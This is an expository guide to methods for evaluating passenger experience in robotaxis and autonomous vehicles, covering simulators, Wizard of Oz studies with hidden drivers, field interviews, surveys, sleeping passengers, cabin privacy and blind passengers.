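Acting out a ride makes people settle details that a written description can leave out. If the passenger says "stop here", whoever is playing the car has to answer, and the team may discover that nobody has decided what the car should say when it can't stop straight away. Acting also gets people to think beyond screens and voices. One group designed a car that hugs its occupants with the seat and belt to show that it has detected an obstruction.

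Strömberg and colleagues recommend starting to act out ideas early, using props, and choosing a concrete scenario in which the car and the person have conflicting goals. They also suggest inviting outsiders to try the result. Designs that depended on people learning over a long period were hard to act out. The person playing the car also understands even mumbled requests, so a successful performance is little evidence that a real voice system would cope.

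The props can also lead participants to design for a driver. One group's imagined car spun its steering wheel away from a user who was unfit to drive, and another's pushed back through the pedal. Both ideas could suit a private Level 4 car that people sometimes drive themselves. A team designing a robotaxi should probably leave out the cardboard steering wheel.

### Horses, butlers and lifts

A design metaphor compares the relationship between car and passenger to a familiar one. In the workshops, each group received cards with metaphors such as a butler, a horse, a guide dog and an elevator, along with blank cards for their own ideas. They discussed several, chose one, and worked out what it implied about who decides, who speaks first and what happens when car and passenger disagree. Then they acted out the result.

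The choice of relationship also influenced how groups designed the interaction, which a team might not notice. Groups that chose a human relationship, such as the butler, tended to rely on voice alone, while those that chose animals or objects made more use of touch. A company that chooses a butler may therefore be partly committed to a voice assistant before comparing it with any alternative.

The elevator is perhaps the most useful of these metaphors for a robotaxi, since it carries people who don't operate it. The group that chose it imagined an elderly person travelling to hospital, and gave the car a few simple choices and distinctive sounds. The shapeshifter was much less helpful, because a car that could behave in any way gave its designers nothing definite to draw or act out. Even good metaphors became restrictive after a while.

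These workshops tested whether metaphors help designers, not whether passengers recognise them. To test recognition, an evaluator could have a few people use the finished interface without telling them the metaphor, then ask what the car reminded them of. If the designers intended a butler and people answer "a pushy salesman", the interface has not conveyed the metaphor.

### Toy cars on a map

With a scale model, the team moves a toy car through a whole trip on a map and stops at each event to ask what the passenger can see, what they know and what they need. None of the participants in the third workshop preferred this method. But Strömberg, Pettersson and colleagues found small-scale scenarios a good basis for collaboration in a workshop with 18 people from universities and industry (*Designing for social experiences with and within autonomous vehicles*, 2018).

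The difference may come from what each workshop studied. The first was about the relationship between the car and the person inside it. The second used the models to study how a car deals with other road users, which is easier to follow from above. A model is therefore a cheap way to find an awkward pick-up point, but it lets everyone around the table see things that the passenger may not, such as a lorry blocking the road.

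### Filming a real route

Chairs and toys depend heavily on imagination, so members of the public may struggle with them. Video gives everyone the same street to look at. Flohr, Janetzko and colleagues (2020), in *Context-Based Interface Prototyping and Evaluation for (Shared) Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simulator in an ordinary office, without any programming:

1. Plan the route and stops, then drive it cautiously on a bright but cloudy day. Fix three identical action cameras to the windscreen and the side windows, cover shiny surfaces, and wear dark clothes to reduce reflections.
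2. Record the car's position with a phone, so that the passenger display can later show the right place on the map.
3. Edit the three films so that their edges match, and add announcements and the sounds of doors and footsteps.
4. Project the films around a group of seats and start everything from one computer.

Nine interface professionals thought aloud during a 20-minute simulated ride. Their main complaint was the sound, so the team added the sounds of doors, signals and other passengers before testing the simulator on 31 members of the public. In the second study, three people said they felt an urge to move with the picture, and another said the interior felt more like "a waiting room". Someone else found it unrealistic that the car always had a free parking space exactly where it needed one. Filming some less convenient stops could address this.

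The film also can't respond to the passenger. If someone asks the car to stop, it drives on unless the team has filmed a stop there. Each yes-or-no choice can double the number of endings, so three choices in a row may need eight. It is more practical to give passengers one choice, or to have the car announce that it will pull over at the next place where it stops in the film.

Footage from a 360-degree camera lets viewers look around more freely. Researchers on ServCity, a British robotaxi project that included the University of Nottingham, used such a camera to film the inside of a taxi. In seven workshops, 25 participants first discussed finding and boarding the taxi while viewing a roadside scene in virtual reality or on a computer. They then discussed the ride, arrival, payment and getting out, with the film as a prompt.

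From these discussions, the researchers derived 12 scales for describing the experience, such as "functional" to "sociable" and "conventional" to "futuristic". They then developed four interface concepts and used the scales to compare how 53 people experienced them, finding significant differences. The scales are useful because a team can decide before testing what kind of experience it wants, since a taxi that scores as highly sociable could work well for a night out but badly for a commute.

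A more immersive presentation may not change people's opinions of a design. *Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2021) compared virtual reality made from real footage, computer-generated virtual reality and ordinary video, with 42 participants. Real footage in virtual reality gave people a stronger sense of being there, but ratings of user experience and trust did not differ significantly. The study tested displays on the outside of a car, and a sample this small could miss modest differences. Still, for comparing two messages, it makes sense to start with ordinary video.

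Virtual reality is easier to justify for events that would be too dangerous to stage on a road. Loughborough University's *Researchers use virtual reality to understand how people respond* describes a study in which 91 people experienced emergencies in a virtual self-driving taxi, including a fire, a flood and a collision. Some participants were children aged 8 to 17, whom most vehicle studies leave out even though they may one day ride alone. The researchers found that people had different safety and accessibility needs. A study like this can show that a child doesn't know whom to call, but it probably can't show how well the child would act in real smoke.

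### A stranger gets in

Other passengers are another source of discomfort on a shared ride. In their study with 31 people, Flohr and colleagues tested whether an actor playing a passenger would make the simulator more convincing. Each participant took two 14-minute rides. On one, an actor walked in without warning at the first stop and left at the second. On the other, participants only heard footsteps and saw on the display that somebody had boarded.

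| Average score | Without actor | With actor |
|---|---|---|
| "I found the ride realistic" (maximum 5) | 3.81 | 4.23 |
| "I felt comfortable" (maximum 5) | 4.07 | 4.03 |
| Sickness symptoms (11 to 100, higher is worse) | 17.3 | 19.7 |

The actor significantly raised the realism rating, but not scores on a standard questionnaire about feeling present in a simulated place. Acceptance of shared vehicles did not change significantly either. Symptoms rose slightly, and Flohr and colleagues advise against using an actor.

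The evidence on sickness is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which detects a change in only one direction, and got p = 0.024 for the overall score. A two-sided test would give about 0.048, which is barely significant even before any correction for testing several scores. The researchers suggest that the higher scores may reflect stress from having a stranger in the cabin.

If so, the actor made the simulation more accurate. Their advice is sensible for testing a map display, where a stranger is a distraction. But if the question is whether people will share a small cabin at night, discomfort with the stranger is part of the result, and the actor needs a fixed script for where to sit, where to look and whether to speak, so that participants all respond to the same behaviour.

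Flohr, Schuß and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Passengers' Information Needs on Fellow Travelers*, followed the earlier advice and used only sounds and a display, partly because of the pandemic. Each of 24 participants took two simulated rides by day and two by night. In one ride of each pair, the display showed the other passengers' names, ages, destinations and photos. This information improved the experience at night and mattered less during the day, but participants worried about privacy.

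Participants judged how reassuring a stranger's photo was, but no stranger ever sat down with them. A follow-up could combine the two experiments by varying both whether an actor is present and whether participants see the personal details. It should also ask participants how they would feel about showing their own name and photo to a stranger, since passengers in a shared car would see each other's details.

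### Hiding the driver in a real car

A Wizard of Oz study on the road provides the motion and live traffic that video lacks. Passengers may believe the car is driving itself, or they may know about the hidden driver and play along.

Researchers at Stanford took the second approach with the Real Road Autonomous Driving Simulator, or RRADS. A researcher drove an ordinary car, separated from the passenger by a partition. The team interviewed 35 people before and after their rides, and each person experienced one of three prototypes. The consent form stated that a licensed driver would operate the car.

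Eight of the 35 participants believed that the car was driving itself, even though the consent form had told them about the driver, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief*. The researchers began to suspect this only after the rides, when they reviewed the video. So an honest consent form doesn't guarantee that participants know a person is driving, and a researcher watching them may not be able to tell what they believe.

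The Stanford team compared RRADS to theatre, where an audience can become involved without mistaking the set for a real building. They said the data seemed the same whether or not people knew about the driver. That is weak evidence that belief doesn't matter, because the comparison was between groups of 8 and 27 people. With groups that small, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

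Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring user comfort in automated driving*, deceived passengers in Delft about who was driving. They told passengers that the person in front was a "safety driver" who would handle emergencies, which explained the person's presence. Each ride began in "manual mode". The driver then changed a display and a voice announced that the autopilot was on, but the same person kept driving.

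### The partition and the wizard's driving

A partition should hide the driver without making the ride less comfortable. The Delft team used wooden shields covered in dark fabric, and also blocked the side windows because reflections might have revealed the driver. Screens in the cabin showed live video from cameras on the van. When discussing their comfort, 20 of the 27 passengers in the final analysis mentioned the screens, and some complained about a low refresh rate. One described the cabin as a "black box with only three screens". If comfort is the main question, it is better to keep the real windows and check for reflections beforehand, both by day and after dark. Pedal and steering noises also need checking, since they can reveal the driver.

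The wizard has to drive in the same style every time. The four Delft drivers practised driving smoothly, braking gently and keeping large distances, but such instructions leave a lot to interpretation. The 2023 paper's list includes "accelerating quickly" without making clear whether drivers should do it or avoid it, while according to the later paper they accelerated smoothly. Numerical limits are clearer, for example no braking above 2 m/s² except in an emergency and at least 2 seconds of headway. The wizards can then practise the route until their recordings stay within those limits, and the evaluator keeps recording throughout the study.

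Each wizard should also drive the same number of rides with each design. If one person drives all the rides with the new display and another all the rides with the old one, nobody can tell whether passengers preferred the display or the driver.

Traffic will still make rides differ, as Flohr and colleagues point out, and this affects the sample size. Suppose comfort ratings would have a standard deviation of 1 point if every ride were identical, and differences between rides add another 0.75 points. The combined figure is:

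√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 points

A study would need about 64 people per group to detect a half-point difference between two designs with 80% power if the rides were identical, but about 100 per group with these varying rides.

### A script for unexpected events

An evaluator who waits for something unusual to happen during a study may never observe it. Waymo's remote staff help about 4 times for every 100 rides in California, so even if every case happened with a passenger on board, a study of 20 rides would have a 44% chance of including none. The evaluator can stage an unexplained halt instead. In the script, the wizard might stop in a particular quiet side street for 40 seconds, with no message for the first 20 seconds and an explanation afterwards. The script should also include conditions for cancelling the stop, such as another car coming up behind.

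A staged ride also needs a rule for unplanned events. The Delft route crossed a canal bridge that occasionally opened for ships, and the drivers had instructions to switch the display to manual mode if it did. That protected the illusion of automated driving, but it would have excluded a situation worth studying, in which a robotaxi has to wait and its passenger wonders whether it has detected the open bridge.

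Staged near-collisions don't belong on public roads. Apart from the danger, other drivers have not agreed to take part.

### Belief, consent and debriefing

An evaluator who relies on deception has to find out whether it worked. The time to ask is after all the ratings but before revealing the truth, because an earlier question about the driver would make people suspicious. A useful order is:

1. "How do you think the car decided when to brake?"
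2. "Who or what was driving, and how sure are you from 0 to 100?"
3. "Did you change your mind during the ride, and if so, when?"

Peng and colleagues asked passengers whether they had noticed any change between the manual and automated modes, but they report no direct check on whether passengers believed the automation was real. Their question could still test passengers' expectations. The same wizard drove in both modes, so a passenger who felt a difference either imagined it or noticed a change in the wizard's driving style.

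Partial belief can distort a comparison. Suppose passengers who believe in the automation rate their safety at 4.5 out of 7 on average, and those who have worked out that a human is driving rate it at 6. If 90% believe with display A and 50% believe with display B, the averages are:

A: 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.65

B: 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.25

Display B appears to make people feel safer, but its only effect was to reveal the hidden driver. Excluding participants who didn't believe the car was driving itself may not fix this, because they can differ from those who did. It is better to report the share of participants who believed it for each design, and to give the results with and without those who didn't.

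Deception also affects consent. Passengers who agree to ride in a vehicle driven by software have not quite agreed to ride with a stranger whose view may be restricted by a partition. An ethics committee will want to know why a study without deception wouldn't answer the research question, and in some cases it would. The theatre approach is probably enough to test whether a message is clear. Deception is easier to defend in a study of trust in automation, because passengers who know about the driver may be rating the driver instead of the automation.

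If the study uses deception, the consent form can say that the researchers will explain some details of the vehicle only afterwards. The wizard needs clear mirrors and the right to abandon the ride, and the passenger needs a way to stop it. In the debriefing, the researcher introduces the driver, explains why the secrecy was necessary and offers to delete the passenger's data. It also helps to ask participants not to tell their neighbours until the study is over, because word can spread easily in a group like the Delft study's panel of local residents.

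### What passengers credited to the automation

The Delft study recruited 39 people, 29 of them over 60 and ten under 33, for a ride around a 7-kilometre loop through town and along a motorway. One of the older people used a walking frame and could not take the ride. The researchers interviewed passengers for about 10 minutes before the ride and 30 minutes after it, asking about driving style, comfort, safety, trust and future activities. Peng and colleagues had hoped to compare the age groups but left the younger people out of the final analysis because the groups were so uneven. The recording of one older passenger's interview was unusable, so the findings describe 27 older people, 25 of whom had a university or higher professional education.

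These passengers liked the van to drive smoothly and cautiously and to react early. Sixteen mentioned the distance it kept from other road users. Knowing the streets helped some passengers predict what the van would do next. The van confused some people by giving way to pedestrians who had no right of way. Several wanted to see it handle harder situations before trusting it.

However, a human was responsible for all of this. One passenger praised the way the van spotted pedestrians from a distance and called it "a perfect driver". When the van was occasionally slow to react to traffic lights, it came across as a distracted human driver. The interviews are good evidence about the kind of driving older passengers want, but they don't show that any particular software drives that way. Software may also annoy people in ways a wizard wouldn't, for example by braking for a plastic bag.

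A team that already has some driving software can reduce this problem by running it in simulation on the same route, then training the wizard to match its speeds, gaps and hesitations. If the software stops for 5 seconds at an empty crossing, the wizard should too, even if the stop seems unnecessary.

### What people do with their time

Staged rides are least reliable for predicting whether passengers will work, sleep or stare out of the window. The Delft passengers were told to observe the driving, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether they would otherwise have read a book. People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017) filmed 14 people inside a simulated autonomous vehicle at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley and interviewed them afterwards. Video can record a passenger reaching for a missing steering wheel, which the passenger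 might not remember, but people are less likely to fall asleep on camera.

Field research can show what people do when nobody has arranged a ride for them. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, describes a project that combined Wizard of Oz tests with ethnography, the close study of people in their everyday lives. One test-track study asked whether people trusted a fully autonomous car and could comfortably do other things in it. The ethnography looked at how people improvise with the technology they already have. This is a useful check on the track results, because someone who is comfortable answering emails during a test may spend their real commutes calling family.

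Novelty is also a problem. Some Delft passengers felt uncomfortable at first because everything was new, then relaxed during the 20-minute ride. Several rides over a few weeks would give a better idea of ordinary use, but each ride gives passengers another chance to discover the wizard. If 10% of the remaining believers work it out on each ride, 59% still believe after five rides and 35% after ten.

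For a long study of how people spend their time in the car, it may be better to stop pretending that the car drives itself. Each household instead borrows a car for two or three weeks, with a professional driver behind a partition who follows a fixed style and doesn't chat. Passengers keep a short diary, and the evaluator ignores the first few days. Because passengers know that a human is driving, their trust ratings won't apply to automation, but the evaluator can see whether they still bring a laptop by the third week.

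## Studying passengers in real driverless vehicles

Robotaxi passengers are making ordinary trips, and some ride several times a week. Researchers can study them without a partition, a hidden driver or a cover story.

Researchers proposed most of the methods for studying passengers before it was possible to use real driverless vehicles. Heikoop, Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2020), in *Automated bus systems in Europe*, found 18 articles on how people experience automated buses. In 16, a steward rode on board. The only study that reported having no steward took place in a warehouse without traffic, and its participants could talk to the researchers at any time. Routes averaged 1.9 km, and none of the reported speeds was above 20 km/h. Almost all the studies relied on questionnaires.

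### Methods for ordinary rides

| Method | Procedure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Interview after a trip | Recruit recent passengers, check a receipt, and go through the trip from booking to getting out | People forget details, and those with strong opinions volunteer |
| Ride-along | Join a passenger on a trip they had already planned, watch, and ask questions afterwards | The passenger is no longer alone |
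| Diary | Have passengers record a short voice note after every trip | People skip the dull trips |
| Repeated survey | Ask the same questions before the first ride and at set points over several months | People who dislike the service drop out |
| Ride ratings | Match each rating to the route, delays and braking | Passengers who leave ratings differ from those who don't |
| Support calls | Sort a random sample of calls by problem, and compare the numbers with total rides | Some people give up or can't call |
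| Incident reports | Combine reports from the operator, the city and emergency services, and remove duplicates | Public and dramatic events are more likely to appear |

The bias in ride ratings can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rides go badly, and 40% of the passengers on those rides leave a rating, compared with 10% of the others. The company receives 40 bad ratings and 90 good ones, so 31% of the ratings are bad although only 10% of the rides were. If unhappy passengers instead delete the app without rating anything, the ratings will understate the share of bad rides. Calling a random sample of passengers who left no rating would show which is happening.

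### Interviews and diaries from Chinese robotaxis

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed passengers and also took robotaxi rides themselves. They recruited 18 people through Chinese social media and personal referrals, and asked for screenshots or trip records to confirm that they had ridden. The interviews took place by voice call in October and November 2025 and lasted 56 minutes on average. Part of each interview went through the journey in four phases to help people remember details.

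| Phase | What the passenger does | A problem that someone described |
|---|---|---|
| Hailing | Books a car and waits for one to accept | The app gave no idea how long this would take |
| Pick-up | Finds the car and unlocks it | The car stopped about 50 metres past the pick-up point |
| Travelling | Fastens the belt, starts the ride and uses the screen | Two robotaxis met at a turn, and neither moved for 10 to 20 minutes |
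| Drop-off | Checks for traffic and gets out | The car stopped beside 200 metres of guardrail, so the passenger had to walk along the road |

Several of the main complaints were about the time before or after the ride, including long waits and fixed stops far from where people wanted to be. A simulator study that begins with the participant already seated can't find these problems.

Deng and He say passengers treated the car as a semi-private space. They felt free to talk, choose the music or open a window without asking a driver. One said it felt like "the car I ordered", whereas an ordinary ride-hailing car felt like the driver's. But most knew about the cameras, and some avoided saying or doing anything private. One passenger wrongly believed the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing.

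Passengers disagreed about safety. Some felt helpless because they couldn't intervene, or doubted that programmers knew enough about real driving. Others felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious and obeyed the rules, and because no tired or angry driver could start an argument with them late at night. A mean safety rating would hide this split, so evaluators should also report the spread of ratings. The 18 interviewees were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

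The researchers also took 22 rides themselves (12 by Deng alone and 10 together) and kept a three-part diary. They noted the circumstances, such as the weather, the purpose of the trip and their mood. During the ride they recorded immediate reactions in voice memos, notes or photographs. They also wrote a fuller account of what happened, how it felt, what they thought the car was doing, and how the ride compared with earlier ones. Someone planning a study could give passengers a shorter version of this template.

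On these rides, the researchers found problems that had not come up in the interviews. Several interviewees had assumed that robotaxis were cleaner than other taxis, but some had rubbish and bad smells in them. In one car, the safety video told passengers to press an emergency button to open the door, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice.

On another ride, the car drove so slowly that Deng panicked and wanted to get out, but she couldn't see an emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong. A staged emergency might not have caused the same confusion, because participants would have known that someone was in charge. But researchers who ride to write about it notice more than ordinary passengers do, so their diaries are better for finding problems than for estimating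 how often they occur.

All 18 interviewees were aged 19 to 29, and 16 had used the same service, Apollo Go. Twelve had taken five rides or fewer, while two had together taken at least 167, more than half of the group's total. A researcher who approaches people as they get out of robotaxis will therefore mostly meet frequent riders. To represent riders rather than rides, the researcher can weight each person by one divided by their number of rides, so that someone who rode 20 times last month counts one-twentieth as much as someone who rode once.

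### Following the same passengers

The most frequent rider in Deng and He's study, who had taken more than 100 rides, worried at first that the car might lose power or its signal, but relaxed when this didn't happen. The other frequent rider, who had taken 67, learned to book a few minutes early because the cars arrived late, and resented the shrinking discounts. Repeated use can therefore improve one part of the experience while another gets worse. Both riders described these changes from memory and may have misremembered how they felt at the start.

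*Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020) acknowledges a related weakness in its survey, which measured trust only once, mostly among people with little experience of automated vehicles. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied an AI scheduling tool for gig drivers, but researchers could adapt its design. Participants used the tool on 7 days within a 14-day period, which allowed for irregular working patterns, and the researchers measured trust repeatedly. The questionnaire before first use had only five items.

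Robotaxi passengers also ride irregularly, so it makes sense to schedule most questionnaires by ride number. A study could ask the same five questions before the first ride and after the first, third, tenth and thirtieth, then contact everyone again after six months whether or not they still ride.

Researchers need to contact people who have stopped riding and ask why, since the mean trust rating can rise when less trusting passengers leave. Suppose 100 people take a first ride, and 60 rate their trust at 6 while 40 rate it at 3, for a mean of 4.8. If the 40 never ride again and the other 60 still give a 6 after their tenth ride, the mean rises to 6, although nobody's rating has changed. Researchers should therefore compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. They should also record fares, since some people may stop riding because their coupons ran out.

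### Passengers who fall asleep

*Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute Waymo ride home in Los Angeles in 2025. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK.

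Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls prompted by sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and nicknamed the calls "sleepers". If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that only about 3% of these calls lead to a hospital trip. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 incidents in 2025.

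Laboratory methods would probably have missed this. Simulator participants are usually sober and take short rides, often during the day, with a researcher nearby. They have to be awake to turn a rating knob or answer a prompt. A test of getting out of the car begins when the evaluator asks the participant to get out, and in a Wizard of Oz study the hidden driver can wake a sleeping passenger.

Even a questionnaire the next morning might have recorded a success, because Kasendar paid only the original $8 fare and said the response made him more likely to use Waymo. The fire crew bore the burden, but a passenger survey doesn't include them.

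Field studies can also miss passengers who fall asleep, because such cases are probably rare. If one ride in 10,000 ends with a passenger asleep, a study of 1,000 rides has less than a 10% chance of including a case, and a study would need about 30,000 rides for a 95% chance. Emergency records are therefore a better starting point. While Cruise, another robotaxi company, was still running trials in San Francisco, there were three 911 calls for its unresponsive passengers within a couple of months, and city officials wrote to the state regulator about them, according to Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of*.

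A study designed to catch the problem and test a solution could have five steps:

1. The operator identifies every ride over three months in which the passenger is still inside two minutes after arrival, and counts all rides by hour of the day.
2. For each case, it records when the car arrived, when staff first spoke to the passenger, when the passenger woke, and whether anyone called 911 or went to hospital.
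3. Independent researchers interview some of these passengers within a week, along with others who got out normally at the same time of night. They also interview remote staff and fire crews.
4. Volunteers sleep in a parked car, and researchers compare ways of waking them, such as a voice, a chime, brighter lights or a phone call. Success means that the person can say where they are within two minutes.
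5. The operator randomly assigns real rides to the best new alert or the existing procedure, and compares the number of 911 calls.

The last step needs a huge sample. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of rides that lead to a 911 call under the two procedures. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of rides in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

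If the new alert cuts the rate from 10 to 5 calls per 100,000 rides, detecting the difference would take about 470,000 rides per group. A university couldn't arrange that, but Waymo, which provides about 51,000 rides a day in California, could finish in under three weeks.

The operator could also reduce the number of calls by waiting longer before making them, which would delay help for the few passengers who are seriously ill. The trial is too small to reveal this harm, because the group with the existing procedure would have about 47 calls, of which one or two would end with a passenger going to hospital. Before the trial begins, doctors should therefore set a maximum waiting time.

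### Complaints, incident reports and company data

Public records leave out much of what happens to passengers. Austin's online dashboard listed 172 incidents involving Waymo cars between July 2024 and March 2026, and the city classed about a third as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). The city counts only what people report to its 311 line or what departments such as police and fire pass on. A driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi may well call the city, but the passenger inside is more likely to call the company. If the dashboard included all 99 sleepers, they would make up 58% of its incidents, so researchers would need to check whether it does before drawing conclusions from the proportions.

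Crash statistics have a different gap because they leave out injuries that occur without a collision. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Yarin and Anand, who both worked on passenger safety at Lyft, argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking has injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars, and that some needed months off work.

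Incident databases can also introduce errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026) attributes the 911 calls to AI systems, but remote staff made the call in Kasendar's case. Anyone using the entry to study how well cars detect medical emergencies would start from a false premise. Researchers should check each incident against the original report before classifying it.

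Operators have much better data, but they don't publish figures on sleeping passengers or emergencies during rides. Waymo's privacy policy allows it to keep a customer's trip history while the account is active and use information to improve its products. The company could therefore connect a poor rating with a late pick-up or a support call, but outside researchers see none of these.

An operator that shares data can still choose which months, cities or types of incident to include. Before seeing any results, the operator and the researcher should agree on definitions, access to every relevant case and the total number of rides, and the researcher's right to publish whatever the outcome. If the operator refuses, passengers can send the researcher their own receipts and screenshots. The sample will be smaller and consist of volunteers, but the operator won't have selected it.

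### Riders, non-riders and the people missing from both

Samples of riders leave out many of the people a service might eventually carry. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that about 7% had ridden in an automated vehicle. This included 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older, and 10.2% of men, compared with 4.1% of women. People with graduate degrees and high incomes were also much more likely to have ridden in one.

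With equal numbers of men and women in the population, a random sample of 100 riders would therefore include only about 29 women. If a fifth of adults are 65 or older, it would include about three people of that age. To learn how older people experience the service, a planner has to recruit them separately and probably offer some of them a first ride. People who can't use the app, can't get a wheelchair into the car or live outside the service area won't appear in any sample of riders, however large.

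Surveys of the public have the opposite weakness, because most respondents have never ridden in a driverless vehicle. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). That is about 64 people, so a percentage based on them alone could be off by around 12 points in either direction.

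The survey still shows what people expect. About 23% considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for services such as Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. But only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Evaluators should ask about crashes separately from harassment and crime, because a question like "Do you feel safe in a robotaxi?" would mix the two opinions.

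National surveys differ on how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. The figure was 5% in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, described in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), and about 10% in a Gallup poll four months earlier, according to the Miami Herald. Ridership was growing, so the dates can't explain the difference, but the wording might. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car" (Pew Research Center, 2026), and someone who had tried one once on holiday could reasonably answer no.

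Surveys can also report different levels of comfort because they group answers differently. Batur and Pendyala count 25% of respondents as comfortable, including those who were "somewhat comfortable". Pew's figure of 7% covers only people who would be extremely or very comfortable. Adding the 16% in Pew's "somewhat comfortable" category brings its total to 23%, close to Batur and Pendyala's figure.

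Both surveys found a large gap between riders and non-riders. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. Riding probably reassures some people, but those who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it. Only a study that asks people before their first ride can separate the two effects. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want to be able to take over if something went wrong, so the desire for some control doesn't seem to fade with riding.

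People's opinion of a company and their willingness to use its service can also change in opposite directions. In 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while their interest in using it grew, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. A tracking study should therefore measure both.

### Safety operators and cabin privacy

A safety operator reassures passengers, as the man in the front did in Delft, but also keeps them from feeling that they have the car to themselves. The operator can also wake a sleeping passenger before anyone calls 911. Results from attended rides, including the Karlsruhe field studies, may therefore overstate perceived safety and understate both the appeal of riding alone and the problems it causes. A researcher who rides along has much the same effect.

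Many services start with operators on board and later remove them, so researchers can measure how an operator's presence affects passengers. Ideally, they would run both kinds of ride over the same few weeks, assign passengers at random, and ask the same questions after each trip. Comparing rides before and after the change would not separate the operator's effect from the effects of software updates and passengers' growing experience.

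An empty front seat can also make the cabin feel more private than it is. In July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo. Remote staff noticed, stopped the car and called 911. Police approached with weapons drawn, according to The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026). In Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), the technology ethicist Irina Raicu said being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". Alessandro Acquisti of MIT questioned whether passengers know the company is monitoring them and how it will use the data.

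Researchers who want to use cabin video therefore need separate consent for the study, even if passengers have accepted the company's terms. The person who booked the ride can't consent for the friends who get in with them. Passengers should also be able to stop the study's recording without ending the ride, and the researcher should report how often they do, because the unrecorded minutes may be the least typical ones.

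Researchers shouldn't promise that nobody else will see the footage, because governments can request it. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases, although these figures cover all its platforms as well as Waymo. It is safest to keep as little data as possible. For a study of sleep, researchers could first check the accuracy of sleep-detection software with volunteers who agree to be watched. The software could then run in the car, recording when each passenger seemed to be asleep and discarding the images immediately.

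## Putting the evaluation together: participants, combined measures and a worked plan

Driver studies recruit people with driving licences because the participants have to drive. Passenger studies often do the same without needing to, as in the Daimler comfort experiment. A driverless car can also carry people who are blind, too young to drive or no longer fit to.

### Passengers who can't drive

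Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, excluded anyone who held a current licence. Their 16 participants were blind or had low vision, with an average age of 56. Seven had driven legally before losing their sight.

The participants met in six groups of up to three, for about two and a half hours. They talked about how they currently travel and heard an audio-described film about Waymo. They then rode through the city for about 45 minutes in a people carrier, commenting as they went. To imitate a driverless ride, the human driver did not speak to them. Back in the laboratory, they handled objects that represented kinds of touch feedback, such as a vibrating disc, a heat pad and Play-Doh. The researchers sorted more than 15 hours of recordings into 591 coded passages.

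Many participants found it fairly easy to imagine trusting the car, because they already trust strangers to drive them. "If we can't see the driver, it might as well be driverless," one said. Ma and colleagues suspect that this trust is fragile, because people can blame the driver for a bad taxi ride but may blame the whole system for a bad robotaxi ride. When the car braked hard, participants wanted to be able to ask what had just happened.

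Their greatest safety concerns were the start and end of the trip. A parked electric car is silent, and one man said a robotaxi's honk stopped before he could locate it. A door that opens by itself could hit someone who can't see it move, and a flush door handle is hard to find by touch. During the ride, participants wanted information on request. Two said that descriptions of things they couldn't see felt almost like mockery. Most preferred speech to vibration patterns, which they would have to memorise.

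These findings are useful for rewriting passenger tasks. A test of finding the right car should specify whether the participant may use a guide dog or a phone, and it should end when their hand is on the correct door. The study is much weaker evidence about trust in software, since the participants knew a person was driving. All of them could get to the laboratory, none had lost their sight recently, and the researchers excluded people with chronic motion sickness.

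Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested how much information a car should give its passengers. In an online study, 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, experienced three videos of a simulated ride. The first gave only safety-related information, the second added the car's actions and route updates, and the third also described the sights and the surroundings at the destination. Trust and user experience improved with more information but levelled off at the second version, which visually impaired participants often preferred.

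This fits the complaints about too much talk. But the fullest version combined the description of the destination with remarks about statues along the way, so the study can't separate their effects, and a designer shouldn't conclude from it that passengers don't need to hear about the destination. Ma's participants wanted to know where the car had stopped and what was beside the door.

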